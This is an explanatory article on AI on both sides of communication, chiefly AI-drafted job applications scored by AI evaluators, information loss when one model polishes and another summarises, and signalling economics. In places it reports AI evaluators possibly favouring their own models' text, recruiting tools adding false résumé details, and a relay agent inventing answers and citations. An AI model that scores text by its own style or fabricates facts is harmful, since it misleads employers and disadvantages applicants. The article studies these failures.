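# AI on Both Ends of Human Communication

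## What it means for AI to be on both ends of a channel

A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, people have used models to write job applications, scientific papers, grant proposals, court filings and ordinary email. Many of the people who receive these texts also use models to summarise, score or answer them. Two-sided AI use means that a model helps write a message and a model also helps read, score or answer it. Some of the consequences are just the effects of AI writing added to the effects of AI reading, while others appear only when the two are combined, and it takes some care to tell these apart.

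### One application, from draft to score

An accountant gives a chatbot her CV and a job advertisement and asks for a cover letter. It writes about 350 words in seconds. She corrects a date and submits the letter with her CV. The employer's software sends the advertisement, the CV and the letter to a second model and instructs it to rate the candidate from 1 to 10. The second model returns an 8. The software sorts the day's applicants by score, and a recruiter opens the files at the top. If the score had been a 6, perhaps nobody at the company would have opened the letter.

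Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, ran a version of this sequence using ten real job advertisements, one of them for an accountant. They matched each advertisement with fifty real CVs, half of them a close fit and half a moderate one. Eleven writer models (the models that produce or edit a submission) each drafted a letter for every candidate, for a total of 5,500 letters. Nine evaluator models (the models that score or rank submissions) then scored each candidate from the CV alone, from the letter alone, and from the two together. Running each evaluation four times produced 414,000 scores.

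The CV-only score is a useful baseline because no writer model has altered the CV. It shows how strong a candidate looks before any AI writing is added, and a letter's effect is the change from that score. From the CV alone, the evaluator models scored close fits 2.25 points higher than moderate fits on average, so their scores reflected real differences between the candidates.

The content can also change between sender and recipient. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruiting software, describes systems that use a model to fill out thin résumés, and warns that they can add plausible but false details about a candidate. A model that later evaluates the résumé receives only the finished text.

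### Degrees of use

The standard academic term, AI-mediated communication, is older than ChatGPT. In 2020 Hancock, Naaman and Levy defined it in *AI-Mediated Communication* as communication between people in which a computational agent acts for one of them by altering, extending or producing messages to pursue that person's goals. They excluded conversations with assistants such as Siri, which represent no other person, and feeds, rankings and email filters, which support communication only indirectly. They distinguished, among other things, how much the agent changes, how far it works without supervision, and whether it serves the sender or the receiver. Most tools at the time served senders, but they expected receivers to use more of them in the future.

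A model that scores job applications fits this definition awkwardly. It doesn't alter any messages, and sorting applicants resembles the filtering that Hancock and colleagues excluded. But their own example of a receiver's tool assesses whether the sender is lying. Two-sided AI use includes the scoring model, because the score largely determines what the applicant's letter achieves.

On the sending side, the lightest use of AI is polishing, where a person writes the message and asks a model to tidy it. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) gave several models the same request to polish a message and keep its meaning. One changed 10% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and another changed 36%. A model can also write the first draft. In April 2023 the freelance marketplace Freelancer launched a tool that generates a cover letter from the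 employer's job description, which the worker can edit or send as it stands. In the most automated case, the software applies for jobs on its own, and the applicant may never see the vacancy or the letter. Daniel Chait, chief executive of the hiring-software company Greenhouse, told Fortune (2026) that for about $20 a job seeker can buy a tool that applies automatically to every job on Greenhouse, which then listed 175,000.

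On the receiving side, a model can summarise an application for a recruiter, who then judges it. It can also score or rank applications, and some systems compare several candidates at once and generate a rationale for each criterion. Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026) describes résumé filters that in effect make the decision, because they stop applications from ever reaching a person. A model can also reply, by offering a recipient ready-made email responses to choose from, as Gmail already did in 2020, or by conducting a job interview.

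These degrees matter because they determine how many people are still involved in the exchange. If an applicant uses AI to polish a letter and the recruiter reads an AI summary of it, both still know roughly what the letter says. But nobody knows what an application says if AI writes and sends it and a filter rejects it automatically.

### Model, instance and provider

"The same AI" can mean the same model, the same instance, or the same provider. A model is defined by its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. An instance is one running copy of a model. A provider is the company that develops the model or runs it for customers. If the accountant and the employer use the same model, the instance that drafts her letter and the instance that scores it share weights but not conversations, so the scoring instance has no record of the drafting. If it still scores her letter higher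 than an equally good one from elsewhere, the cause is the weights and the text, not a message between the two instances.

Such a match is plausible because most chatbot users use ChatGPT. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 44% use ChatGPT. The Next Web (2026) reports the survey's other figures: 24% use Google's Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Claude, and 49% use any chatbot. So about nine in ten chatbot users use ChatGPT, and two chatbot users picked at random would both use it roughly four times in five.

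That overstates how often the models themselves match. ChatGPT has run on many different models, people use more than one chatbot, and an employer's screening software is seldom a consumer chatbot. But screening software does draw on the same few providers. As Pagan and colleagues point out, an employer without a custom screening system is far more likely to call a provider's hosted model than to run its own. Their nine evaluator models come from only four providers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek). A writer and an evaluator can therefore be the same model, two models from one provider, or unrelated models.

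### Three jobs of a written message

A cover letter tells the receiver facts about the sender, such as that she has eight years of bookkeeping experience and a professional qualification, and can start in March. It also shows things she need not state, such as how well she writes, how carefully she read the advertisement, and how much she wants the job. Finally, it helps the receiver choose among senders, but only if their letters differ. A recruiter who receives a hundred letters that are all excellent in the same way can't use them to choose among the applicants.

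A model can leave one of these jobs intact and damage another. Chen and Chen tested for this by measuring a message's topic and overall sentiment separately from signals such as how rude or distressed its writer was, because an edit may preserve the topic and sentiment but erase those signals. Choosing has also become harder because recruiters now handle about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, according to figures from the recruiting firm Ashby reported by Axios. Chait's complaint concerns the third job. He told Paoli (2025), in *‘Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters’*, that when applicants use the same tools to build their letters from the job description, "you end up basically not being able to tell anyone apart."

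### The two-by-two design

To measure the effect of having AI on both ends, a researcher needs to compare all four combinations of a human or AI writer with a human or AI reader. Here are invented average scores out of 10 for letters about the same set of candidates.

| | Human reader | AI reader |
|---|---|---|
| **Human writer** | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| **AI writer** | 6.5 | 8.5 |

With a human reader, switching to an AI writer raises the score by 0.5. With an AI reader, the same switch raises it by 1.5. The interaction effect is the gap between those two gains, a difference of differences. Writing S for the average score, with the writer first and the reader second (H for human, A for AI):

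interaction = (S_AA − S_HA) − (S_AH − S_HH) = (8.5 − 7.0) − (6.5 − 6.0) = 1.0

If the one-sided effects only added up, the AI–AI cell would be 6.0 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 7.5. It is 8.5, and the extra point appears only when AI is on both sides.

Now change a single number.

| | Human reader | AI reader |
|---|---|---|
| **Human writer** | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| **AI writer** | 7.5 | 8.5 |

In the second table, the AI–AI cell is still the highest, at 8.5, but the interaction is zero. Human readers also rate the AI letters 1.5 points higher, so those letters may be better, and the AI reader scores both kinds of letter one point higher than human readers do. An employer who looked only at the right-hand column would see the same numbers in both tables. Favouritism towards machine text could explain the first table but explains the second poorly, and only the human readers' scores distinguish the two.

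Real application data are also hard to interpret because applicants choose whether to use AI. ZipRecruiter's *AI-Powered Job Seekers Are Twice as Likely to Land an Offer* (2026) found that 92% of job seekers with graduate degrees use AI in their search, compared with 60% of those whose education ended at high school. Comparing AI-assisted letters with unassisted ones therefore partly measures differences in education. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing versions of the same candidate's application. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) does this with 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models were widely used. It replaces each résumé's executive summary with a model's version and leaves the work history, skills and education unchanged.

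Even with the candidates held fixed, a positive interaction does not prove that the AI reader gives machine text special treatment, because readers use scales differently. Suppose human readers score letters between 5 and 7 while the AI reader ranges from 2 to 10. A letter that both consider somewhat better might then gain half a point from the humans and a point and a half from the model. That would produce the pattern in the first table even if neither reader treated machine text differently. Including human-written letters of clearly different quality would help test this, by showing whether the AI reader spreads those scores out as well. Pagan and colleagues met the same problem when comparing one evaluator model with another. They used each evaluator's scores to rank the eleven letters for each candidate, then measured how far a writer model landed from the middle position.

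Their grid of writers and evaluators also separates self-preference from a writer model's general ability to score well, which a single pairing mixes up. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text above text of equal quality from a person or another model. Some writer models produce letters that score well with nearly every evaluator. If a model gives its own letters high marks and eight other models do the same, its marks are little evidence of self-preference. But the study has no human-written letters or human readers, so it covers only the AI–AI cell. It can compare models with one another but cannot measure the interaction effect.

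### How common is AI on each side of hiring?

Survey estimates of the share of applicants who use AI range from under half to about three quarters, and the high ones come mostly from companies that sell products to applicants or employers. NACE's *Ready or Reluctant* (2026), from a US association of college career offices and employers, found that 46% of more than 1,860 graduating seniors had used AI in their job search. NACE's *Student Attitudes* put the figure for the previous class at 33%. About 65% of those users, or roughly a fifth of all seniors, had used it for a cover letter. Symplicity's *The AI-Assisted Applicant* (2026) reports 74% among 2,200 students surveyed in April 2026. Symplicity sells recruiting software, but its question also covered internships and every stage of recruiting, so commercial interest may not explain the whole gap.

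Greenhouse also found a figure of 74%, among 1,200 US job seekers. Its release, *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), describes them only as "personally using AI". Paoli reported the figure as the share who polish their applications with AI, a stronger claim that the release does not support. Greenhouse's *The 2026 AI in Hiring Report* (2026) is not independent confirmation, because it lists the same numbers of US respondents and probably uses the same survey. In Britain, *AI in Job Applications 2026* (2026), from the charity job board CharityJob, reports that 64% of 3,207 candidates used AI, up from just under half the year before. Civil Society's *Almost two-thirds of charity job candidates using AI, survey finds* (2026) dates the fieldwork to June 2025, so the figure is already old.

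All of these count people who have used AI at least once. The share of messages can be much lower. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) draws on Freelancer's own records from 2023, covering 5 million cover letters in two job categories. Of the workers with access to the platform's writing tool, 64.6% tried it, yet it helped write only 16.8% of all letters. (Letters that workers pasted in from ChatGPT would not show up in that count.)

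Employers' answers vary even more. SHRM, a membership body for human resources staff that sells AI training, surveyed its panel in December 2025 and found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting and 39% used it somewhere in HR. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, the HR figure was 60%. The data are unweighted, and the published account gives the sample size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that 79% of 1,000 US hiring managers told Resume Genius, a résumé-tool company, that their firms use AI somewhere in hiring, mainly for administrative and early-stage tasks. Neither the 27% nor the 79% is the share of employers who let a model score applicants. The common uses listed by SHRM (2026) include résumé screening and candidate matching, but also writing job postings, where the employer is the sender.

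Applicants notice AI at the interview stage. Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* is based on a 2026 survey of 1,200 US workers. The company's November 2025 release gave the share as 54%. LinkedIn, which sells tools to both sides, surveyed 19,113 consumers and 6,554 HR professionals worldwide. Fortune (2026) reported that a majority of the applicants already used AI in their search or planned to, a figure that combines current users with people who only intend to use it.

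These surveys questioned applicants and employers separately, so we can only guess how often both sides use AI in the same case. If use on one side were independent of use on the other, the lower pair of US figures (46% and 27%) would give AI on both ends in about 12% of cases, and the higher pair (74% and 79%) in about 58%. Independence is unlikely. Large employers attract more applications and use more AI, and a person with an automatic tool sends far more applications than one who writes each letter by hand. Under each pair's definition of use, the share of applications with AI on both ends is therefore probably higher than these estimates.

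## What survives when one model writes and another summarises

Suppose a manager types a note to a colleague: "Can't do Thursday. Friday probably fine, depends on the auditors. Bit worried about the Q3 figures." She asks a model to turn this into a proper email, and it writes 150 courteous words. The colleague's mail program condenses them to one line: "Unavailable Thursday; suggests Friday to go over Q3 figures." The summary is readable and mostly right, but it leaves out a fact (Friday depends on the auditors), the manager's uncertainty (she said "probably") and her worried tone.

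Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu (2025), in *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication*, call this cycle of inflating and compressing text a "communication theater". They don't measure how often the same message is both inflated and compressed, but ordinary products can do each. *PersonaMail* (2026), a study of email-writing tools, describes MailMaestro, in which the sender picks a tone and a length, and Friday Email, which offers fifteen tones and buttons to extend, rewrite or shorten a draft. According to the same study, people most commonly prompt Google's Gemini and then edit the result by hand in Gmail. For recipients, Gmail, Outlook and Apple's Mail app can all summarise messages. Recipients can usually still open the full text, so how much they miss by reading a summary depends partly on how often they do.

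### A ceiling on what the second model can know

Information theory sets a limit on this process. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Let X be what the sender means, Y the email and Z the summary. If the summarising model sees only the email, the summary can depend on the sender's meaning only through the email. The data-processing inequality then holds:

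I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The same reasoning applies one step earlier, because the writer model receives only the manager's note. A model that receives only the previous text can add words and guesses, but not information about what she meant.

Take a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether the manager can attend, and assume that both answers are equally likely beforehand, so that the fact is worth one bit. The writer model gets it wrong with probability 0.1, and the summariser independently reverses whatever it reads with probability 0.1. The summary is wrong when exactly one of them errs (if both do, the errors cancel):

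0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

At an error rate p, 1 − H(p) bits of information remain, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). That gives 0.53 bits after the first step and 0.32 after the second. An 18% error rate destroys about two thirds of the information because the colleague cannot tell which summaries are wrong.

The inequality sets only an upper limit, so a loss is possible but not inevitable. If the writer model adds only padding and the summariser removes only padding, everything survives. Much of what models write is padding. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a model rewrote wordy solutions to mathematics problems as briefly as it could, which cut a typical one from about 2,100 characters to 590. The compressed size, which mostly reflects what a model cannot predict, fell by only about 40%. The deleted text was therefore largely predictable filler, but some of it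 was less predictable.

Losses can also build up over repeated summaries. *ConCise* (2026) analyses systems that search for information in rounds. If each round rewrites the previous summary, an early fact can be lost in any later rewrite. A system that only appends new conclusions keeps the earlier ones intact. The email equivalent would be to send the manager's three-sentence note along with the polished version.

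The email no longer sets the limit if the summariser can also open the manager's calendar, shared files or earlier emails. If W is this extra material, the limit rises to I(X;Y,W), the information that the email and W together contain about what she means. The summariser might then find out that the auditors leave on Friday at noon, even if the email doesn't mention it. A writer model can also get past the limit by asking the manager which auditors she means before drafting.

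### Facts

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested what models drop in practice by running a game of telephone between instances of one model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each instance received a text with an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent, and had no memory of earlier steps. After 100 steps, a final instance shared the text with a human reader. Ghafouri and Ferrara repeated the whole chain 100 times for each starting text.

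Their test of facts tracked 26 details in an invented 195-word news story about a city renovating its libraries. On average, 8.8 details (34%) remained after 100 steps. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, and the story eventually shrank to about 50 words. The city's name survived in every chain, the city council in half of them and the vote count in 30%. Hedges, such as a councillor's remark that the budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step. The final step, addressed to a human, recovered almost nothing, as one would expect from a model that saw only the shortened text.

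People then read either the original story or a short version from the end of a chain, and answered four factual questions. Readers of the original got 81% of the answers right, compared with 42% for readers of the short version. Most readers of the short version still knew what the project would cost and how many residents supported it. But only 2% knew how many jobs it would create, and 1% could identify the councillor who had opposed it.

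The 34% figure doesn't estimate what survives in email, because an email goes through two steps, not 100. The half-lives are more useful here, because quotations, percentages and hedges mostly disappeared within one to three steps. But these also depend on the instruction. Asking for the important parts encourages a shorter text, and a model told to keep every date and condition might preserve more. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) provides some evidence for this. Models repeatedly translated English documents into other languages and back, and distortion built up over the rounds, but tighter prompts and a lower temperature (a setting that makes word choice less random) reduced it.

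### Stance

An editor can change a writer's stance by changing a single word, even while leaving every name and number in place. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised them after comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the comments to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

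One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". When asked to edit the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's premise. It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, which no longer follows, but deleted "perhaps".

Abdulhai and colleagues measured change across all the essays using embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and in a common direction, even when the models were asked for minimal edits. But embeddings reflect style as well as meaning, so a large movement doesn't prove that the argument changed. The examples show that models sometimes reverse an argument, but they don't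 show how often.

In an experiment from the same paper, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. A control group of 45 worked without AI, and the other 55 could use GPT-4o mini as they liked. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among people who had the model generate much of the text than in the control group. These heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the control group was with theirs. People who used the model mainly for information or advice wrote essays much like the control group's.

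The design doesn't support the conclusion that the model talked people out of their opinions. Access to the model was random, but participants chose how heavily to use it, and those with no firm view on money and happiness may have been the most willing to let it write for them. The essays from 2021 are stronger evidence because the models and the students revised the same drafts.

Abdulhai and colleagues also examined 18,000 peer reviews from ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They chose 9,000 papers that each had one review by a person and one by a model, according to detection software. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for the human ones. (The paper's abstract calls this "a full point", but the difference is 0.3.) The AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility, while the human ones were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity.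 We can't tell from this whether the models misreported what their users thought, because we don't know what those reviewers would have written unaided.

To test certainty directly, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from extremely tentative to absurdly confident, and sent each through their chains. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 and ended close to 4.4. Hedged texts became firmer and overconfident ones milder, and 98.5% of the variance between them disappeared. So if two models have handled a manager's message, the colleague who receives "Friday works" can't tell whether the manager was sure.

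Readers rated the processed versions as more credible than the originals, whether the original was tentative or overconfident. This may be partly because the originals were odd. One called weight loss a "biological certainty", and it is reasonable to trust a toned-down version more. But a single summary can also overstate ordinary, carefully qualified text. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) cites Peters and Chin-Yee, who found that AI summaries of scientific studies often leave out details that limit a result's scope and so generalise too far.

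Messages that contain several views or reasons can also lose some of them. Ghafouri and Ferrara started one set of chains from a balanced text with three perspectives on data privacy. After 100 steps, fewer than one of the three survived on average, and only 59% of the texts still acknowledged a trade-off. The models had mostly turned "some people argue" into a framework with headings and advice, rather than taking sides.

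In another test, a text gave two strong and two weak arguments about a policy. By the end, 25% of the strong arguments' key terms remained, against 14% for the weak ones, while arguments for and against the policy survived about equally well. Weak arguments seemed to lose more of their terms when they shared a text with other arguments. An environmental case for denser housing kept 34% of its terms when it appeared alone and 14% when it appeared with three other arguments. Across all eight arguments in the study, however, the extra loss for weak ones was not statistically significant. If the manager gives four reasons for moving a deadline, the summary may keep the most familiar one, which may not be the one that matters most to her.

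### Emotional tone

Tone can disappear when a model polishes a message, before another model summarises it. Chen and Chen assembled 33,841 messages that people had already rated for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and distress. Four fairly small models polished a set of test messages. A separate model, trained on unpolished messages, estimated the writer's state from the text before and after polishing. Chen and Chen compared these estimates with the human ratings.

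After polishing by the model Qwen3-14B, the reader's estimates of toxicity kept 94% of their original correlation with the human ratings, compared with 42% after polishing by Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the difference came from how heavily each model edited. For every 10% of a message that a model rewrote, the toxicity signal fell by 9.7 points and the politeness signal by 7.8, but the signals for topic, sentiment, irony and empathy each fell by less than one point. In one case Llama turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", which kept the topic but removed the contempt.

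A model could score poorly on polished messages because it wasn't trained on them. Chen and Chen tested this by retraining the model on polished messages, which recovered 39% of the lost toxicity signal and 54% of the lost politeness signal. Most of the remaining loss is probably permanent, because polishing had turned messages of very different hostility into nearly the same text, although a more capable model might recover somewhat more. Telling a language model that AI had polished the message and asking what the original writer felt closed only 6% of the gap.

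This may not be a failure, since someone who asks for polish may want the insult removed, in which case the polished email expresses her intention better than her draft did. The loss matters to receivers who need to know how the sender feels, such as a support desk that wants to reach its angriest customers first. In a simulation in which half the senders polished with Llama, ranking messages by toxicity identified 73% of the most hostile tenth of senders when they wrote unaided, and 6% when they polished. Asking for the tone to stay the same did not reliably fix this, because one model ignored the request and another complied mainly by changing almost nothing. Most of the test messages were tweets, online comments and similar text, and all the readers were models, so the figures for people reading email could be quite different.

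At the receiver's end, the instruction to address a human may matter more than the number of steps. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote posts expressing different emotions about a change of job. After 100 steps between AI agents, 96% of the anxious posts still read as anxious and 94% of the angry ones as angry. After one more step, in which the AI was told to address a human reader, only 27% still read as anxious and 59% as angry, and most of the rest had become hopeful. This suggests that the manager's worry is most likely to be lost in the last step, when the assistant addresses her colleague. But Ghafouri and Ferrara tested this instruction only on texts from the end of a chain, so its effect on a fresh email is unknown.

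Abdulhai and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their models added emotional words to the student essays. General revisions raised positive vocabulary by 37–54% and negative vocabulary by 24–38%. Chen and Chen's comparison with an audio compressor, which makes quiet passages louder and narrows the volume range, helps to explain this. After Llama's polishing, the calmest writers seemed much more distressed, and the most distressed writers only a little more so. The average level of emotion can therefore rise while the difference between calm and desperate senders shrinks.

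These three studies show losses when a model edits and when models relay text, but none has the full two-by-two design needed to test whether having AI at both ends does additional damage. The combined loss could even be smaller than the sum of the two, because the summariser can't delete a "probably" that the writer model has already deleted.

### Judging a sender who may have used AI

Receivers' opinion of the sender also depends heavily on whether they think a model wrote the message. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues ran two randomised experiments on "smart replies", the short ready-made answers that messaging programs suggest. The suggestions made conversations faster and more positive, but people thought less of a partner they suspected of using them.

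Bingjie Liu of Ohio State University and colleagues studied friendship in the same year. Their 208 participants wrote to a fictional friend, Taylor, about topics such as burnout or a coming birthday, and received a reply, according to The Decoder's *Don't use ChatGPT to message friends if you want healthy relationships*. Participants who learned that Taylor had used AI thought Taylor had made less effort, and felt less satisfied with the friendship. Help from another person had much the same effect, according to Ohio State University's *Liu Published in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships* (2023), so participants apparently objected to outsourcing the message rather than to AI itself. The assumption that using AI means less effort can also be wrong. Ohio State University's *Researcher Spotlight* describes later findings that people often put more work into refining an AI-assisted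 message than into writing one alone.

In both of these studies, the receivers knew about the AI or had a reason to suspect it. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, studied what happens when nobody mentions it. In November 2024 they showed each of 647 American adults one of four emails from "Alex": a thank-you to a friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter for a data analyst job, or feedback to a colleague. ChatGPT had written all four, but readers were given different information about its role. The readers then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence. The averages below are on a standardised scale where zero is roughly the overall average.

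| What readers knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it alone | 0.39 |
| Nothing about its origin | 0.43 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

The penalty for known AI use is very large, at 1.69 standard deviations. But readers who heard nothing about AI judged Alex just as favourably as those who believed that Alex had written every word. Even an explicit reminder had only a modest effect. If readers in the "could be either" group averaged the two certain cases according to how likely they thought each was, their implied probability p of AI authorship solves

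0.13 = (1 − p) × 0.39 + p × (−0.94)

which gives about 19%. For the cover letter it was only 14%.

Zhu and Molnar consider this too trusting, because 45.7% of the same participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But that figure is the share of people who used AI for any message, while the 19% is a guess about whether AI wrote a single message entirely. Freelancer's records of its writing tool showed that these two measures can differ widely, so the 19% guess may not be far off. The readers who heard nothing about AI are better evidence of naivety, because their ratings suggest they had no suspicion at all.

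A second experiment seven months later, with 654 people and new material such as a dating profile and apologies by text message, gave the same result. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that readers who knew about the AI thought the sender had made less mental effort and the text reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. These two beliefs fully accounted for the penalty. In a summary for the University of Michigan, Molnar writes that people who used AI at least every other day were no more suspicious by default than people who never used it. However, both experiments used hypothetical scenarios, and suspicion may have grown since the more recent one, which dates from about mid-2025.

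Zhu and Molnar tested only messages written entirely by AI, not the more common case of partial help. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins tested both in an experiment with 547 people and found a penalty for AI-assisted messages as well as for fully generated ones. Senders therefore have a reason not to disclose their use of AI, but the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* describes research in which disclosure reduced trust and later exposure reduced it even more.

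People read the message itself in all these experiments, so none tested how people judge a sender from a summary. A colleague who sees only a one-line summary has much less from which to judge the manager's sincerity or care, whoever wrote the email.

### Interviewing the sender

Rafi and colleagues propose replacing the cycle of expansion and summary with a system called LAAC ("LLM as a Communicator"). One agent interviews the sender about what she wants to convey. A second turns the transcript into a structured record, which the sender can check and correct. The receiver then questions a third agent, which answers only from that record. The manager would not need the 150 courteous words, and her colleague could ask whether Friday is certain.

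The interview uses the exception to the data-processing inequality, because a model that asks questions can learn things the manager's note left out. The third agent sees only the record, so if the colleague asks about something that isn't there, it should answer that it doesn't know.

Rafi and colleagues built a version for academic papers, using Anthropic's Claude for all three agents, and tested it on five published computer science papers. It captured abstracts and main contributions with roughly 85–90% accuracy by human judgment, but detailed methods and statistical results with only 60–70%. An exact figure such as 94.3% accuracy could become "high accuracy" in the record. When they processed one interview transcript ten times at various temperatures, a limitation the author had mentioned appeared in only seven of the ten records.

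The answers to receivers were no more dependable. In a test with 50 questions, some directly answerable, some requiring inference and some unanswerable, the third agent answered 82% of the directly answerable ones accurately. When the record contained no answer, it invented one 31% of the time. It also sometimes made up page numbers or author names for citations. The 31% comes from few cases, since only some of the 50 questions were unanswerable, and newer models may do better. But an invented answer is arguably worse here than in an ordinary summary, because the colleague has no email to check it against.

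Rafi and colleagues suggest that senders confirm the record before anyone else uses it, and that each statement in it link to the part of the interview it came from. They did not put the same papers through the usual expansion and summary, so their tests don't show whether LAAC loses less than the practice it would replace. Another possible safeguard is to forward unanswered questions to the sender. That would give the colleague real answers, but it would take up some of the time the manager was using the model to save.

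## Effort as a signal, and what hiring loses when writing is free

A receiver can learn from the effort a sender put into a message as well as from its words. A tailored cover letter is a sign of care and interest only if it was tedious to write. If a model can write the same letter in seconds, the employer may learn nothing from it about the applicant's care or interest.

### Spence's argument

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained how a tedious task can reveal ability. His main example was education, but his premises fit a cover letter equally well:

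1. Workers differ in ability, and employers can't see ability before they hire.
2. Employers offer more to a worker they believe to be able.
3. Workers can do something that employers do see, such as writing a tailored letter.
4. Writing it costs able workers less than it costs others.
5. The reward for being taken for able is greater than the cost to an able worker, but smaller than the cost to anyone else.

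Able workers then write the letter and the rest don't bother. Employers who expected this find they were right when they hire, so nobody has a reason to behave differently. The letter is a costly signal, an action that reveals a hidden quality because it is easier for people who have that quality.

Suppose that any worker gains 40 from being seen as able, and that the time and effort of writing a tailored letter is a loss of 20 for able workers and 60 for everyone else. An able worker who writes one gains 40 − 20 = 20 overall, while anyone else would lose 60 − 40 = 20. Only able workers write letters, so an employer who hires letter-writers gets able workers.

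Now a model cuts both costs to 1. As long as employers keep trusting letters, every worker gains 39 by sending one. So everyone sends one, and employers soon find that a letter no longer indicates anything about ability. Workers still can't stop writing them, because an employer may assume the worst about the only applicant who doesn't send one.

Equal effort weakens the signal here more than low effort does. If the model had left the effort at 1 for able workers and 3 for the others, an employer could ask for twenty times as much tailored material, which would bring the effort back to 20 and 60. When the effort is 1 for everybody, asking for more material raises it by the same amount for everybody.

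### Claims that cost nothing, and claims an employer can check

A letter also contains assertions, such as "I am a fast learner". Economists call these cheap talk, meaning messages that take no effort to send, whether or not they are true. Every applicant wants to be seen as a fast learner, so an employer learns nothing from the sentence.

Cheap talk can still be informative when the two sides want roughly the same thing. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how informative it can be. Suppose an applicant's skill lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only she knows it. The employer wants to put her in the grade that matches her skill, and she wants a grade 0.1 higher. She can't credibly state an exact figure, because she would always add a little, but she can credibly say whether her skill is above or below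 0.3. The employer then puts her in the middle of the range she names, at 0.15 or 0.65. An applicant at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. Anyone less skilled prefers 0.15 and anyone more skilled prefers 0.65, so nobody gains by lying.

If applicants want a grade 0.25 or more above their skill, even this coarse message stops being informative. An applicant who wants the job regardless of her skill is well past that point when she describes her ability. She is more believable when she says whether she prefers day or night shifts, because a bad match would hurt her too.

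Checkable evidence is credible because the employer can verify it, not because it took effort to write. If an accountant gives her licence number, the employer can look it up. If most licensed accountants would mention their licence, the employer can also infer that an applicant who doesn't mention one probably doesn't have one.

A writing model therefore mainly affects the tailoring in a letter. Employers had reason to trust tailoring only because it took work, so it loses its value when a model can do it. Assertions already took no effort, and a licence number remains good evidence as long as the employer checks it.

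### More applications for every job

Letters that take less time to write also encourage people to apply more widely. An application is worth sending if the chance of success, multiplied by the value of the job, exceeds the value of the time it takes. If a job is worth $1,000 to a worker and each application takes $20 worth of her time, she needs a chance above 2%. If a model cuts that to $1 worth, a chance above 0.1% is enough.

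Application numbers have risen. In 2025 LinkedIn reported 45% more applications than a year earlier, according to press coverage cited in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. Ashby's figure is about 291 applications per hire, and Axios reports that employers take almost 25% longer to fill a job than before the pandemic. None of these figures isolates the effect of language models. One-click application buttons and a weak job market also increase applications.

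*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) reports from Freelancer's internal records that the average coding job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT's release and 63 afterwards. The number of jobs posted per month barely changed, so the increase came from more workers applying, and each applying more often. An application's chance of success fell by more than half.

Galdin and Silbert estimate from employers' clicks that employers considered about 12 applications per job before ChatGPT and 17 afterwards, but that the share they considered fell by 14 percentage points. A careful letter doesn't help an applicant if the employer never opens it. An employer with 63 letters and time for 17 also has a reason to use a model for the first reading, which raises the separate problem of whether such models favour machine-written text.

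### What a tailored letter was worth

Galdin and Silbert mainly asked whether employers had used letters as signals, and whether they stopped. They studied 61,000 fixed-price coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications to them. Each application consists of a bid (the price the worker asks) and a short written proposal.

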